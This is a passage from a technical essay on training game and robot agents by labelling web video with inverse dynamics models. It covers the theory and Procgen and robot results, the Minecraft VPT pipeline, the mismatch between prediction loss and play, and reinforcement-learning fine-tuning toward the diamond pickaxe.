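Baker and colleagues estimate, based on the experiment with 3,000 hours, that 100 hours of contractor data are needed to make use of the web videos. At $20 an hour, that would cost $2,000. However, the IDM that labelled the videos for their main agent was trained on a seed of 1,962 hours, which cost about $40,000.

The $2,000 also leaves out about $8,000 for 420 hours of house-building, used to fine-tune one version of the agent. Contractor payments for the whole project came to about $160,000, including payments for recordings that were never used. Still, even $40,000 is less than 3% of what 70,000 hours of labelled play would have cost.

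A seed can be a tiny share of the data and still contain many hours of video. Standard Intelligence trained its IDM on 40,000 hours of contractors' screen recordings and used it to label 11 million hours of video. The seed was 0.4% of the total, compared with 2.8% for the Minecraft seed, but it was twenty times as long.

### Two ways to use an IDM

Morin and colleagues use a simplified model to study why an IDM needs fewer labels and whether the same would be true outside Minecraft, neither of which the Minecraft results show. In the model, a person in state s takes action a and ends up in state s′.

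They consider two ways to get a policy from an IDM. The first is to label videos and clone the labels, as in Minecraft. The second is to pair the IDM with a video planner. Let v(s′ | s) be the probability that the next state is s′, and let ĥ(a | s, s′) be the probability that the learned IDM gives to action a. (The hat marks something learned from limited labels.) The planner draws s′ from v and then a from ĥ, so its overall probability of taking action a is

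π̂(a | s) = ∫ ĥ(a | s, s′) v(s′ | s) ds′

The integral averages the IDM's predictions over every possible next state, weighted by how often each state occurs. Morin and colleagues call π̂ the *IDM-based policy*.

Suppose a player is standing at a tree. In 70% of videos that reach this point, cracks appear in the trunk, and the IDM then gives "attack" a probability of 0.95. In the other 30%, the player turns away, and the IDM gives "attack" a probability of 0.05. The planner attacks with probability

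0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.05 = 0.68

Labelling 1,000 such videos instead gives the label "attack" to about 665 of the 700 with cracks and about 15 of the other 300, or 680 in all. Behavioural cloning matches the frequency of the labels, so the cloned policy also attacks with probability 0.68.

The two methods therefore reach the same policy if they have unlimited video, models flexible enough to fit it and perfect training. In practice they can differ, and a planner is usually slower because it must predict what comes next before acting.

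If the IDM were perfect, the learned policy would match the demonstrators' policy, π. Multiplying a perfect IDM, h, by v gives the true probability of each pair of action and next state, and summing over the next states leaves the probability of the action alone, which is π. Ordinary cloning also reaches π with unlimited labels, so the two methods differ only in how close they get to it with a few labels.

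### How the IDM's errors affect the policy

To measure how close, Morin and colleagues use the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, or KL divergence. For true probabilities p and a model's probabilities q, it is

D(p ‖ q) = Σ p log(p / q)

This is the extra loss from using q when the truth is p, measured on the same logarithmic scale as in behavioural cloning. It is zero if the two match and positive otherwise.

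The IDM's error is the average of D(h ‖ ĥ) over the transitions that demonstrators make. Written out, it is the average of log(h / ĥ). Multiplying the top and bottom of the fraction by v changes nothing:

log [h(a | s, s′) / ĥ(a | s, s′)] = log [h(a | s, s′) v(s′ | s) / (ĥ(a | s, s′) v(s′ | s))]

The top is now the true probability of the pair (a, s′), and the bottom is the probability that the learned model implies. The IDM's error is therefore also the error on pairs. A pair's probability can be split the other way round, into the probability of the action and the probability of the next state given that action. The error splits in the same way:

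average D(h ‖ ĥ) = average D(π ‖ π̂) + average D(p(s′ | s, a) ‖ p̂(s′ | s, a))

Here p̂ is the learned model's version of what each action leads to. The last term can't be negative, so

average D(π ‖ π̂) ≤ average D(h ‖ ĥ)

The policy's error is never larger than the IDM's, and it can be much smaller. Suppose half the players at a fork go left and half go right, and the IDM gives the wrong direction a probability of 0.1. The IDM's error is −log 0.9, or about 0.105. The policy goes left with probability 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5, which matches the players, because the mistakes in the two directions cancel out. If every player goes left, there are no opposite mistakes to cancel, so the policy goes left with probability 0.9 and its error is also about 0.105.

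This result depends on Morin and colleagues' assumption that the seed and the videos show the same kind of expert doing the same task. In the earlier scrolling example, contractors preferred Page Down while people on the web preferred the space bar. Because h is the perfect IDM for the people in the videos, an IDM trained on the contractors would keep some error by this measure no matter how large the seed was.

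### A simpler thing to learn

The bound is useful only if the IDM gets close to h with fewer labels than a cloned policy needs to get close to π. This comparison measures each model against its own ideal, so having an easier prediction task does not in itself favour the IDM. Morin and colleagues argue that the IDM usually learns faster, although it has twice as many inputs, which alone would suggest slower learning. They give two reasons, the first being that the rule it has to learn is simpler.

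The paper illustrates this with mazes. The state is the agent's position (x, y), and each action moves it one square unless a wall is in the way. The demonstrator knows the route and never walks into a wall. If the change in position, s′ − s, is (1, 0), the action must have been "right", wherever in the maze it happened.

A *linear classifier* can learn this rule. It is one of the simplest models in machine learning. It gives each action a score, which is a weighted sum of the inputs, and chooses the action with the highest score. These scores are enough for the IDM:

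| Action | Score | Score when s′ − s = (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Right | x′ − x | 1 |
| Left | x − x′ | −1 |
| Up | y′ − y | 0 |
| Down | y − y′ | 0 |

A policy sees only the x and y coordinates, and a linear classifier can only use these to divide the maze into four straight-edged regions, one for each action. But the correct direction can change from one square to the next, so the policy more or less has to memorise the route.

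In tests on mazes of 10 by 10, 20 by 20 and 50 by 50 squares, a linear IDM reached perfect accuracy once it had enough labels, but a linear policy never did. A five-layer neural network policy could reach it, but needed more labels than the linear IDM, and the gap grew with maze size. The pattern was similar when the models received pictures of the maze instead of coordinates.

The IDM also did better when both models were five-layer networks. Classical learning theory would predict the opposite, because the IDM's extra inputs made its network more flexible than the policy's. Morin and colleagues attribute the result to the known tendency of neural networks to learn simple rules when several fit the data.

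Varied goals make the difference larger. When the exit moved from one run to the next, a policy needed the exit's location to choose a direction. The IDM could infer the action without it, because a step to the right looks the same wherever the person is heading. This matters for web video, where people have many goals that nobody has written down.

The IDM-based policy still needs a source for the route, and in these tests the researchers gave it a perfect video model, equivalent to unlimited footage of people solving the maze. The unlabelled video supplies the hard part, which is what people do and when, so the labels only have to connect movements to keys and the seed can be small.

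### A less random thing to learn

The second reason is that people's actions are often unpredictable beforehand but obvious from what happens next. On average, knowing the next state cannot make the action more uncertain, and it often removes all uncertainty.

Random behaviour takes many examples to learn. Suppose people at some square go right half the time. After 25 labelled visits, the observed share going right will typically be off by about 10 percentage points, since √(0.5 × 0.5 / 25) = 0.1. Halving that error takes 100 visits. An inverse dynamics model (IDM) can learn to recognise a step to the right from a few examples, however random people's choices are.

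Morin and colleagues tested this on an open grid of 20 by 20 squares, where the agent had to get from the top left corner to the bottom right. The demonstrator went right with a fixed probability and otherwise went down. The full dataset had 26 routes of 38 steps each, and they varied the share of steps with labels. The agent had only 38 steps to reach the corner, so one wasted step meant failure. With few labels, the cloned policy did worse as the demonstrator became more random. Labelling with an IDM was much less affected, even though both methods used the same kind of network.

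Schäfer, Choudhury and colleagues (2026), in *When does predictive inverse dynamics outperform behavior cloning?*, reach a similar conclusion by studying video planners. They measure errors in squared distance, which suits actions such as steering. For ideal models, knowing the true future state reduces the average error by

Δ = average over s of Var(E[a | s, s′])

where E[a | s, s′] is the average action among people who went from s to s′, and the variance is taken over the possible next states. If half the drivers steer fully left (−1) and half fully right (+1), a policy that has to give a single answer does best with 0, for a squared error of 1. If the next state shows which way they went, the error drops to 0 and Δ is 1.

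A planner, however, has to predict the future, and wrong predictions introduce a bias. Roughly speaking, the planner beats cloning when the square of this bias is smaller than Δ. The later conference version of the paper adds that prediction also introduces some variance. Labelling a recording avoids having to predict the future at the inference stage, because the recording already contains the real next frame.

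Schäfer and colleagues gave cloning and the planner the same labelled demonstrations and no extra video. In four simple navigation tasks, cloning needed three times as many demonstrations as the planner on average, and up to five times as many. In the video game *Bleeding Edge*, where the task was to follow a 36-second route past 11 milestones, cloning needed 66% more demonstrations than the planner to reach an 80% success rate. These gains are far smaller than the hundredfold figure from Minecraft, but they come from splitting the problem in two, without the unlabelled video that is the approach's main attraction.

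### Sixteen games and two robot tests

Mazes are convenient for the theory because the rule for inferring actions is so simple. Morin and colleagues also compared labelling with cloning on Procgen, a set of 16 arcade-style games played from pixels. They had 2.6 million transitions per game and varied how many were labelled. Cloning could use only the labelled transitions, while the IDM trained on them and then labelled the rest. Both methods had the same total number of training steps, and they averaged the results over three runs.

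Labelling was better by orders of magnitude in 9 of the 16 games, presumably in the number of labels needed to reach a given score. It gained little or nothing in the other seven, so the premise holds in many games but far from all.

The two proposed causes account for some of the variation. Labelling's average advantage was larger in games where the character moves only when the player presses a key. The policy was more random than the IDM in all 16 games, and labelling tended to gain more where that difference was larger. With only 16 games, this is modest support for the theory. A related method, LAPO, first learns latent actions from the unlabelled video, and it often did better than either labelling or cloning when labels were very scarce.

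The robot tests used fewer demonstrations:

| Test | Task | Labelled demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| Push-T | Push a T-shaped block into a marked position | 10 |
| LIBERO-10 | Ten long tasks for a simulated robot arm | 2 per task, 20 in all |

In both tests, the researchers provided action labels for about 5% of the demonstrations and supplied all of the demonstrations as unlabelled video. Methods that used an IDM beat cloning in most settings. The margin was especially large on Push-T, where the action is the position of the pushing tool, which the IDM can infer almost directly from the next frames. Video planners did slightly better than labelling, perhaps because the amount of video was limited.

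Every model in these tests, including the cloned policy, started from a network that had already learned to predict the unlabelled videos. The advantage of using an IDM was therefore in addition to whatever the network had learned about the scene from those videos. The researchers also trained single networks that could either choose an action directly or predict the next frames and infer the action from them. Inferring the action from predicted frames worked as well as choosing it directly, or better.

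### When a small seed is not enough

Momentum is one reason for the weak results in some Procgen games. In a maze, a change of position shows which key the player pressed. A spaceship in *Caveflyer* keeps drifting after the player lets go, so the same change of position could come from a new keypress or an earlier one. Gravity in jumping games and moving platforms in *Leaper* have the same effect.

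Some of this problem may come from the design of the experiment, since the IDM received only two frames. Suppose a ship's speed changes by one unit whenever the player presses a key. With three positions in a row, x₀, x₁ and x₂, the change in speed is

(x₂ − x₁) − (x₁ − x₀)

This is again a weighted sum of the inputs, so a linear classifier could use it to infer the key. The Minecraft IDM took 128 frames as input, so it could easily detect this kind of motion. Momentum should be a smaller obstacle for models with longer inputs, although they need enough examples to learn how it works.

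More frames don't help when an action has no visible effect. Morin and colleagues tested this in a maze where the agent sometimes stays put whatever action it takes. When the agent doesn't move, the IDM can only guess what the demonstrator would have done at that square, so it has to learn the policy. The IDM kept its advantage as long as the agent moved some of the time, and lost it completely when the agent never moved.

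Unobserved factors can be just as damaging. *Adversarial Active Exploration for Inverse Dynamics Model Learning* (2018) compared several ways of collecting data to train IDMs for a robot arm. All of them, including expert demonstrations, failed on a task that involved sliding an object. The paper suggests that IDMs are hard to learn when the result depends partly on factors the robot can't observe.

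The policy can also be the easier of the two to learn. Robertson and Walter (2020), in *Concurrent Training Improves the Performance of Behavioral Cloning from Observation*, assume that a model's error shrinks in proportion to √(K / n), where K measures the complexity of what it has to learn and n is the number of labels. For equal errors, the numbers of labels must then satisfy

n(cloning) / n(IDM) = K(policy) / K(IDM)

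The number of labels needed for cloning grows in proportion to the policy's complexity, so a policy 100 times as complex as the IDM needs 100 times as many labels as the IDM does. If the policy is simpler than the IDM, cloning needs fewer labels, and it makes more sense to clone the labelled data directly. For example, a driver who holds the accelerator down for the whole race follows a trivial policy, but inferring the key from a shaking camera is harder. This may be partly why Pillai and colleagues found so little difference between IDMs and policies in Trackmania, where drivers accelerate most of the time.

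Finally, a seed has to cover the situations that appear in the videos, however many hours it contains. Schneider and colleagues measured this in Pokémon Emerald, where new kinds of scenes appear as the player advances. Their initial IDM identified the direction of movement correctly only 60% of the time on recordings from another playthrough. After repeated retraining on the agent's own progress, accuracy rose to 81%. When they kept the initial IDM fixed and trained policies on its labels, none reached the third of the game's 12 milestones. Coverage is less of a problem in Minecraft, because walking, digging and crafting look much the same after ten hours of play as at the start.

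## From web video to a policy: the Minecraft system

A cheap labelled dataset and an accurate inverse dynamics model (IDM) help only if the web has enough skilled play to label and cloning the inferred actions produces a useful agent. Baker and colleagues tested both conditions in Minecraft in 2022. Their agent is now dated, and later models such as *NitroGen* clone play from many games at once, but the Minecraft work is still worth following in detail because they reported results for every stage, including some they could not fully explain.

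### Finding and cleaning the videos

The researchers first searched for public videos using phrases such as "minecraft survival for beginners" and "let's play minecraft episode 1". In survival mode, players start with nothing and have to gather or craft everything they own. The researchers then dropped videos whose titles or descriptions mentioned game consoles, multiplayer games, time-lapses or installation guides, which left about 270,000 hours of video.

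Much of that footage was still unsuitable. Some videos had a channel logo or the player's face in a corner, and others showed different game modes or weren't Minecraft at all. Five workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, sorted 8,800 frames into clean survival play, survival play with something drawn over it, and everything else. They could recognise survival mode by the rows of hearts and drumsticks at the bottom of the screen, which show the player's health and hunger. The labelling cost $320.

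Baker and colleagues converted each labelled frame into a list of features using CLIP, a network pretrained to match images with text, and trained a simple classifier on those features. They ran the classifier on three frames per second of video and kept the videos in which at least 80% of these frames were clean. After smoothing out isolated misjudgements, they extracted every clean stretch that lasted at least five seconds. About 70,000 hours remained, roughly a quarter of the original footage.

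The web held enough Minecraft video, and the researchers estimated that they could have collected more than a million hours. But they had chosen the game partly because so much video was available, as it is one of the most played in the world. The classifier's output was also based only on how a frame looked and did not separate good players from bad ones, so the policy would learn from both.

### Cloning the inferred actions

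The IDM then labelled every tick of the clean video. Because early agents had stood still most of the time, Baker and colleagues deleted all the ticks labelled idle. They later found that deleting only runs of three or more idle ticks worked slightly better, but by then they had trained their largest models.

The policy also needed a way to choose among more than 120 million combinations of keys and mouse movements. To avoid the mismatched combinations that come from choosing each key separately, the researchers had it make one joint choice, after ruling out combinations that make no sense. Forward and back exclude each other, as do left and right, and sprinting and sneaking, so each pair has three options, including neither. The player can select one of nine item slots or none. Four other buttons are each on or off, and the mouse either moves or stays still. Opening the inventory excludes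 everything else, so it adds a single option:

3³ × 10 × 2⁴ × 2 + 1 = 8,641

If the policy chooses to move the mouse, a second output picks one of 11 × 11 = 121 movements.

Training minimised the usual cloning loss, with labels drawn from the IDM in place of recorded actions:

minimise over θ: Σₜ −log π_θ(aₜ | o₁, …, oₜ), where aₜ ~ p_IDM(aₜ | o₁, …, o_T)

Here θ stands for the policy's adjustable weights, ~ means "drawn at random from", and T is the last frame of the clip. The IDM labels a tick partly from later frames, so the policy has to learn what the screen tends to look like just before people act.

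The policy network had half a billion weights and almost the same design as the IDM, but it had no access to later frames. The clean video came to about five billion ticks before the idle ones were removed. Training made 30 passes through the data and took nine days on 720 graphics processors.

### One crafting table every five hours

Baker and colleagues tested the agent zero-shot, without giving it a goal, in 2,500 hour-long episodes that each began in an ordinary survival world. It chopped down trees, turned the logs into planks and sometimes made the planks into a crafting table, which players need to make most tools. It swam, hunted animals, ate berries and mushrooms, killed zombies at night and took items from chests in villages. It had also learned "pillar jumping", in which a player climbs by repeatedly jumping and placing a block underneath.

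The agent was nevertheless poor at crafting. It made an average of 0.19 crafting tables per hour, compared with 5.44 for the contractors. Beyond the table, it crafted only some sticks.

The lack of a goal probably explains little of this gap. A perfect imitator placed in a new world would act as people do there, and most people make a crafting table early on. Players on the web may craft less than the contractors did, but a 29-fold difference seems too large to come from differences in what players prefer to do.

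A more likely reason is that small errors add up over a long task. A proficient player takes about 970 actions to make a crafting table. Suppose that at each tick the agent has a 0.5% chance of wandering off and abandoning the task. Its chance of finishing is then

0.995⁹⁷⁰ ≈ 0.008

If the chance of wandering off were 0.1%, the result would be 0.38, nearly 50 times as high. The calculation is too pessimistic because a real agent can return to a task it has abandoned. But it suggests that a tiny improvement in predicting single actions could turn a task the agent almost never completes into one it often completes.

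### Two kinds of further practice

Baker and colleagues next used behavioural cloning to fine-tune the agent separately on two narrower datasets. The first was the 3,000 hours of web clips of early play that they had also used to compare seed sizes. The second was 420 hours of recordings in which contractors started in a new world and had ten minutes to build a basic house from wood, dirt and sand. Many contractors spent the first two minutes making a wooden pickaxe and then a set of stone tools.

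The table compares each fine-tuned agent with the original.

| | Web clips of early play | House building |
|---|---|---|
| Hours | About 3,000 | 420 |
| Action labels | Inferred | Recorded |
| Logs collected | 4.3 times as many | 7 times |
| Planks | 6.1 times | 59 times |
| Crafting tables | 2.5 times | 213 times |
| All crafted items | 5.5 times | 59 times |
| New skills | None | Wooden and stone tools |

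The web clips only made existing skills more frequent, which isn't surprising because they were already part of the pretraining data. The house-building data added skills that take much longer. To make a wooden tool, the agent has to place the crafting table on the ground, open it and use a new menu. A proficient player needs 1.2 minutes from the start of the game to make a wooden tool and 2.3 minutes to make a stone one.

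The 213-fold increase is less impressive than it sounds. If it applies to the original rate of 0.19 tables per hour, the fine-tuned agent made about 40 crafting tables an hour, which is seven times as many as the contractors made in ordinary play and more than any player needs. The house-building recordings covered only the first minutes in a new world, and the agent could see only the last few seconds of its own play, so it probably kept repeating the opening. Crafting rates therefore measure how readily an agent performs a skill more than how far it gets in the game.

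It is also unclear why the house-building data worked so much better, because the experiment changed three things at once. The recordings had true action labels, were full of crafting, and came from the same game engine that the researchers used for testing, so the agent could get used to how the test would look.

Pretraining on web video was still essential. A policy trained only on the house-building data did far worse than one pretrained first. The agent's zero-shot play stopped improving about a third of the way through pretraining, but later snapshots kept giving better results after fine-tuning. The model was evidently still learning things that did not show in its zero-shot play.

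### How much video the policy needed

Baker and colleagues trained policies on amounts of data ranging from one hour to the full 70,000 hours. More data generally led to more log collection, mining and crafting. They then fine-tuned every policy on the house-building data. The policy pretrained on the full 70,000 hours made tables and wooden tools at rates orders of magnitude higher, and it was the only one that made stone tools.

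However, the data source and model size changed along with the amount of data. Policies trained on up to 1,000 hours learned from contractors' recorded actions, while those trained on 5,000 hours or more learned from web videos with inferred actions. All the policies had 71 million weights except the last, which had 500 million.

The switch from recorded to inferred actions probably makes web video look less valuable than it is. Policies trained on the small datasets made no crafting tables, even though those datasets had better labels and came from the game engine used in the tests. However, the web videos probably show a much wider range of players, which could help regardless of the number of hours.

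In a separate comparison, a policy with 71 million weights, trained on all the web video, crafted more zero-shot than the large policy did, so the larger model is unlikely to explain the better zero-shot play at 70,000 hours. After fine-tuning, though, the large policy crafted more, so the stone tools could be due to the extra data, the larger model or both.

In autonomous driving, extra data has brought shrinking improvements in prediction. *Data Scaling Laws for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) measured how far a predicted driving path ended from the human driver's path. It estimates that, starting from 8,192 hours of training data, reducing this error by another 1% would take about 4,000 more hours, and reducing it by 3% would take 29,000. Whether such gains justify collecting more data depends on how much a small improvement in prediction helps the agent act.

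### Better predictions, worse play

In Minecraft, better prediction did not reliably mean better play. Baker and colleagues write that the mismatch often made their progress slow and hard-won.

The policy's loss on contractor recordings started rising after seven passes through the web videos. The agent's play did not decline, and its results after fine-tuning kept improving, even though a rising loss normally indicates that a model is getting worse.

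Model size produced a stranger result. The researchers compared three policies trained on the web videos:

| Weights | Passes through the data | Loss on web videos | Loss on contractor play | Zero-shot crafting | Crafting after house-building data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 71 million | 15 | Highest | Lowest | Best | Worst |
| 248 million | 15 | Middle | Middle | Middle | Middle |
| 500 million | 30 | Lowest | Highest | Worst | Best |

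The smallest policy made a few wooden tools zero-shot. The model with the lowest loss on web videos performed worst zero-shot but best after fine-tuning.

Baker and colleagues suggest that distribution shift explains this. Web videos look slightly different from the game engine that produced both the contractor recordings and the tests. A larger model may rely more on visual details peculiar to web video, which would hurt its performance when those details are missing. It would also have learned more about Minecraft in general, so a little training on footage from the test engine would be enough for it to outperform the smaller models.

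They have some evidence for this. After a few steps of fine-tuning on the house-building data, all three policies got much better at predicting a separate set of contractor recordings, and the largest was now the most accurate. The two datasets look alike, but contractors also produced both, so the policies may have adapted to how contractors play. The authors call the investigation inconclusive, and each result comes from a single training run.

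The inferred labels are another possible explanation. The IDM also labelled the web videos used to measure the loss, so a policy could lower that loss by learning to reproduce the IDM's systematic mistakes. A larger model would be better at this, which would raise its loss on recordings with true actions. Fine-tuning on the house-building data would then correct for both the bad labels and the unfamiliar look, so the experiment can't separate the two explanations. A cleaner test would be to recolour and compress contractor recordings to look like web videos, leaving the actions unchanged. If the unfamiliar look is the cause, the larger models should do better on the altered recordings.

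The rising contractor loss may have a simpler cause, because the loss depends on a policy's confidence as well as its choices. Suppose a policy chooses between two actions and favours the correct one in 90% of ticks, always with a probability of 0.9. Its average loss is

0.9 × 0.105 + 0.1 × 2.303 = 0.33

With more training, it favours the correct action in 92% of ticks but is now 99% confident every time. Its average loss becomes

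0.92 × 0.010 + 0.08 × 4.605 = 0.38

The loss has risen even though the policy now chooses the correct action more often. This could explain why play held steady despite the higher loss, but not why the smallest model played best.

### What later studies add

Pearce, Rashid and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Pre-training Agents and World Models*, attribute the mismatch between loss and performance to repeated data. They argue that loss is a good guide when a model sees each example only once, and support this by reanalysing an earlier study of simple games. The correlation between loss and score was stronger than −0.94 in every game, where −1 would be a perfect match between lower loss and higher scores. The Minecraft policy went through its data 30 times, but its loss on held-out web videos kept falling, so ordinary overfitting doesn't explain the mismatch. Another difference is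 that the demonstrators in the simple games were skilled programs, which are much more consistent than a crowd of human players.

Driving provides the best evidence that scale can improve prediction and behaviour together. In *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning*, Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues (2025) at the self-driving company Waymo trained a series of models on 447,000 hours of human driving. They then briefly fine-tuned each model to follow a route and let it drive in simulation. A run counted as a failure if the car collided or covered a much longer or shorter distance than the human driver had. Failures fell steadily as the researchers used more computing power for pretraining, roughly in step with the loss.

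Baniodeh and colleagues think earlier studies found a mismatch because they compared models with different designs. That doesn't explain the Minecraft result, since the three policies had the same basic design. But the Waymo result is compatible with distribution shift as the cause. The driving models received the positions and speeds of cars instead of camera images, so they could not pick up visual peculiarities of their training videos. The researchers also tested them after fine-tuning, and the largest Minecraft policy did best at that stage too.

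A policy can predict demonstrations accurately and still fail at the task. In *Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?*, Cowling (2026) trained four types of policy to pick up a ball and drop it in a basket, using between 12 and 200 demonstrations. The type that predicted unseen demonstrations most accurately succeeded in only 3 of 110 attempts, and the arm never moved in 96% of attempts. The demonstrations began with a pause before the person moved the arm, so a policy could predict them well by staying still, much as the early Minecraft agents did. Testing on recorded demonstrations could not reveal the problem, because the person always started moving eventually.

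When Cowling cut the pauses from the training data, success rose from 2 of 40 attempts to 34 of 70, although measured prediction error did not improve. The room was dimmer in the tests than in the demonstrations, and in brighter light the same policies started moving in 16 of 50 attempts instead of 2. These results come from one task on one robot arm, but they show that a modest visual change can have a large effect on a cloned policy.

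Cowling also found that a policy's loss can rise during training while its actions improve. For one type of policy, the loss on unseen demonstrations rose to between 3.5 and 5.1 times its starting value, while the error in the policy's actions fell by up to 29%. That policy's loss measures how well it repairs deliberately corrupted actions, so the cause differs from anything in Minecraft.

Some measures taken from recordings predict actual driving better than others. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) compared eight driving systems and notes that the average distance from the human's path has been an unreliable predictor. A score combining safety, progress and other qualities did much better, with a rank correlation of 0.90, though it still ranked some systems in the wrong order. Progress along the route was a better predictor than avoiding collisions, because overly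 cautious systems ran out of time when they had to drive.

The closest recent parallel to the Minecraft experiments is Yue, Salia and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Behavior Cloning Improves Causal Reasoning*. They recorded 8,300 hours of labelled play in more than 40 games and trained policies with 150 million to 1.2 billion weights. For the largest, the loss on unseen play closely followed

L(D) = 1.111 + (17 / D)^0.234

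where D is the number of training frames. The first number is a floor that no amount of data would remove. Each doubling of the data cut the rest of the loss by about 15%.

They also tested the policies in two games of their own, a hovercraft race and a simple shooting game. The last row is a policy that they first pretrained on about ten times as much web video with inferred actions, then fine-tuned on the labelled play:

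| Policy | Lap time in seconds (lower is better) | Shooting score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| 150 million weights | 42 | 24 |
| 300 million | 37 | 21 |
| 600 million | 44 | 28 |
| 1.2 billion | 37 | 37 |
| 600 million, with web video | 38 | 24 |

Each number is an average of three runs, so the smaller differences may be due to chance. The largest policy did best overall. The researchers also preferred its play in commercial games when they rated videos without knowing which model was playing. Increasing model size did not produce the reversal seen in Minecraft. These four policies learned from true labels, and the training data included both test games, so the results fit either explanation for that reversal.

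Yue and colleagues found that tiny visual differences can affect how well a policy plays. Their policies predicted recorded play well but at first performed poorly in live games, because the training videos had been compressed and the live picture had not. A difference between two ways of shrinking the picture also contributed, even though the results looked identical to people. Varying the colours, blur and noise of the training frames reduced the problem considerably. This makes distribution shift a more credible explanation for the Minecraft results, although the experiment did not test whether larger models are more sensitive to such differences.

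Pretraining on web video substantially lowered the 600-million-weight policy's loss on unseen play, but did not consistently improve how it played. Its lap time improved, its shooting score got worse, and the raters had no significant preference for its play in commercial games. Yue and colleagues suspect that it learned movements from footage of unrelated games that looked out of place. The amount of labelled data may matter too. Their policy had thousands of labelled hours to learn from with or without web video, whereas the Minecraft agent had 420 hours of labelled house building and 70,000 hours of video from the same game.

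## Putting the prior to work: rewards and goals

Imitation alone, even if perfect, doesn't direct an agent towards a particular task. The Minecraft policy chops wood about as often as people in the same position would, regardless of whether wood is needed. *Learning to play* (2025), a study of agents for 3D games, similarly criticises earlier models that only generate behaviour for offering no way to steer it.

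Researchers can give the policy a task by training it further on a reward or by adding a stated goal as an input. The fifth premise is that starting from a cloned policy reduces the training needed for this step, or makes the step possible where it was not before.

### Ten minutes to make a diamond pickaxe

Baker and colleagues tested rewards on the task of making a diamond pickaxe, which takes a proficient player more than 20 minutes, or about 24,000 actions. The agent started in a new world and had ten minutes to finish. It had to make wooden and stone pickaxes, mine iron ore, smelt it in a furnace and make an iron pickaxe. It then had to find three diamonds deep underground, among lava and monsters.

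The researchers rewarded the agent for obtaining 15 items along the way. A wooden pickaxe earned 1 point, an iron pickaxe 4 and a diamond pickaxe 8. The researchers divided the points for items that players need in bulk, so each of the first 20 planks earned 1/20 of a point and further planks earned nothing.

These rewards could still mislead the agent. Once it has a wooden pickaxe, the fastest way to get cobblestone is to dig straight down, but that leaves behind the crafting table it needs to make a stone pickaxe. The rewards were also far apart. People often take more than 10,000 actions to find a diamond once they have an iron pickaxe.

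Training ran for about 1.4 million episodes, equivalent to 27 years of continuous play. It took six days on 80 graphics processors and nearly 57,000 ordinary ones. To save computing power, the researchers used the policy with 248 million weights. They compared four conditions, with one training run each:

| Starting policy | Penalty for leaving the prior | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Random | No | Almost no reward |
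| Pretrained on web video | Yes | Reward of about 13; reached iron ore and furnaces |
| Also fine-tuned on web clips of early play | Yes | Reward of about 25; made diamond pickaxes |
| Also fine-tuned on web clips of early play | No | Stalled after 100,000 episodes; got no further than crafting tables |

The policy pretrained only on web video learned to make furnaces but not to smelt iron in them. The videos showed people smelting iron, but the policy was probably so unlikely to do it, even with the right materials, that it never collected the reward. The fine-tuned policy, or *early-game policy*, did learn to smelt iron.

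In a preliminary comparison, the policy fine-tuned on house building could already make stone tools and earned more reward at first, but the early-game policy overtook it after 800,000 episodes and showed signs of smelting iron. House building rarely requires iron, so the house-building policy's narrower prior may have made smelting less likely.

The best agent compares well with human players who had the same objective:

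| Item | Agent | Human players |
|---|---|---|
| Iron pickaxe | Over 80% | 57% |
| Diamond | Almost 20% | 15% |
| Diamond pickaxe | 2.5% | 12% |

Baker and colleagues describe the agent as human-level at making iron pickaxes and mining diamonds. The human figures count what contractors obtained in the first ten minutes of 20-minute sessions, so the contractors had less reason to hurry. The agent also had far more practice at this task than any person.

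The agent was weakest at the last step, making a diamond pickaxe. For both the agent and people, about a quarter of the episodes with an iron pickaxe also produced a diamond. But people who found a diamond went on to make the diamond pickaxe 80% of the time (12 / 15), while the agent did so only about one time in eight (2.5 / 20). The agent probably found the three diamonds it needed too rarely to get much practice at this step.

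### Keeping skills until they pay

The early-game policy stalled without the penalty because it forgot skills before they could earn a reward. Rewarding an agent for collecting logs changes weights that the network also uses for other behaviours. If the agent has never made a wooden pickaxe, no reward corrects the damage to that skill. By the time it has enough planks and sticks, it may no longer tend to open a crafting table.

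Baker and colleagues therefore kept a frozen copy of the starting policy, π₀, and penalised the policy in training, π, for moving away from it. The penalty uses the KL divergence, D, introduced earlier:

penalty = ρ × D(π₀ ‖ π)

Here ρ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose the agent is standing at a crafting table, and the prior opens it with probability 0.1. Training on logs has lowered the new policy's probability to 0.001. Before multiplying by ρ, the penalty is

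0.1 × log(0.1 / 0.001) + 0.9 × log(0.9 / 0.999) ≈ 0.37

The penalty grows without limit as the probability falls towards zero. Raising the probability from 0.1 to 0.5 also brings a penalty of about 0.37, but the reward for a wooden pickaxe can offset it. The policy can therefore strengthen behaviours that earn reward and still keep those that have not earned any yet available.

The penalty also changes how the agent explores. Reinforcement learning often includes a bonus for acting randomly, so that an agent that doesn't yet know which actions are good tries all of them. When the actions are keyboard and mouse inputs, this mostly produces twitching. The penalty replaces this bonus, so when the agent estimates that its options are equally valuable, it does what people tend to do.

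The strength of the penalty required some care. When ρ was too high, the agent could not pursue the reward properly, and when it was too low, the agent forgot its skills. The researchers started at 0.2 and multiplied ρ by 0.9995 after each of about 4,000 rounds of training. By the end it was

0.2 × 0.9995⁴⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.027

or about a seventh of its starting value. They loosened the tie to human behaviour deliberately, so that the agent could eventually maximise the reward however differently from people it had to act. The penalty was there to preserve skills, which is a different aim from keeping behaviour safe.

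Forgetting may not be the only reason the run without the penalty failed. At the usual learning rate, that agent did not even learn to collect logs, so the researchers tried five rates and used the best, about a seventh of the usual one. They suspect that the penalty also stabilises training by preventing destructively large changes early on, which makes faster learning possible.

### Was the task impossible without the prior?

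Baker and colleagues describe their hardest tasks as impossible to learn from scratch with reinforcement learning. Their evidence is one failed run with one algorithm, and a better algorithm might have succeeded.

Hafner and colleagues' DreamerV3 agent later learned to find diamonds without any human data. It learns a *world model*, which predicts the result of each action, and practises within those predictions as well as collecting experience in the game. It found at least one diamond in all ten training runs. Each run used one graphics processor for nine days, whereas pretraining the largest Minecraft policy took 720 processors for nine days.

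However, DreamerV3 had an easier version of the task. Besides the simplified crafting and block breaking, it received an exact count of every item it held, as well as its health and hunger levels. It also had up to 30 minutes per episode and needed only a diamond, not a diamond pickaxe.

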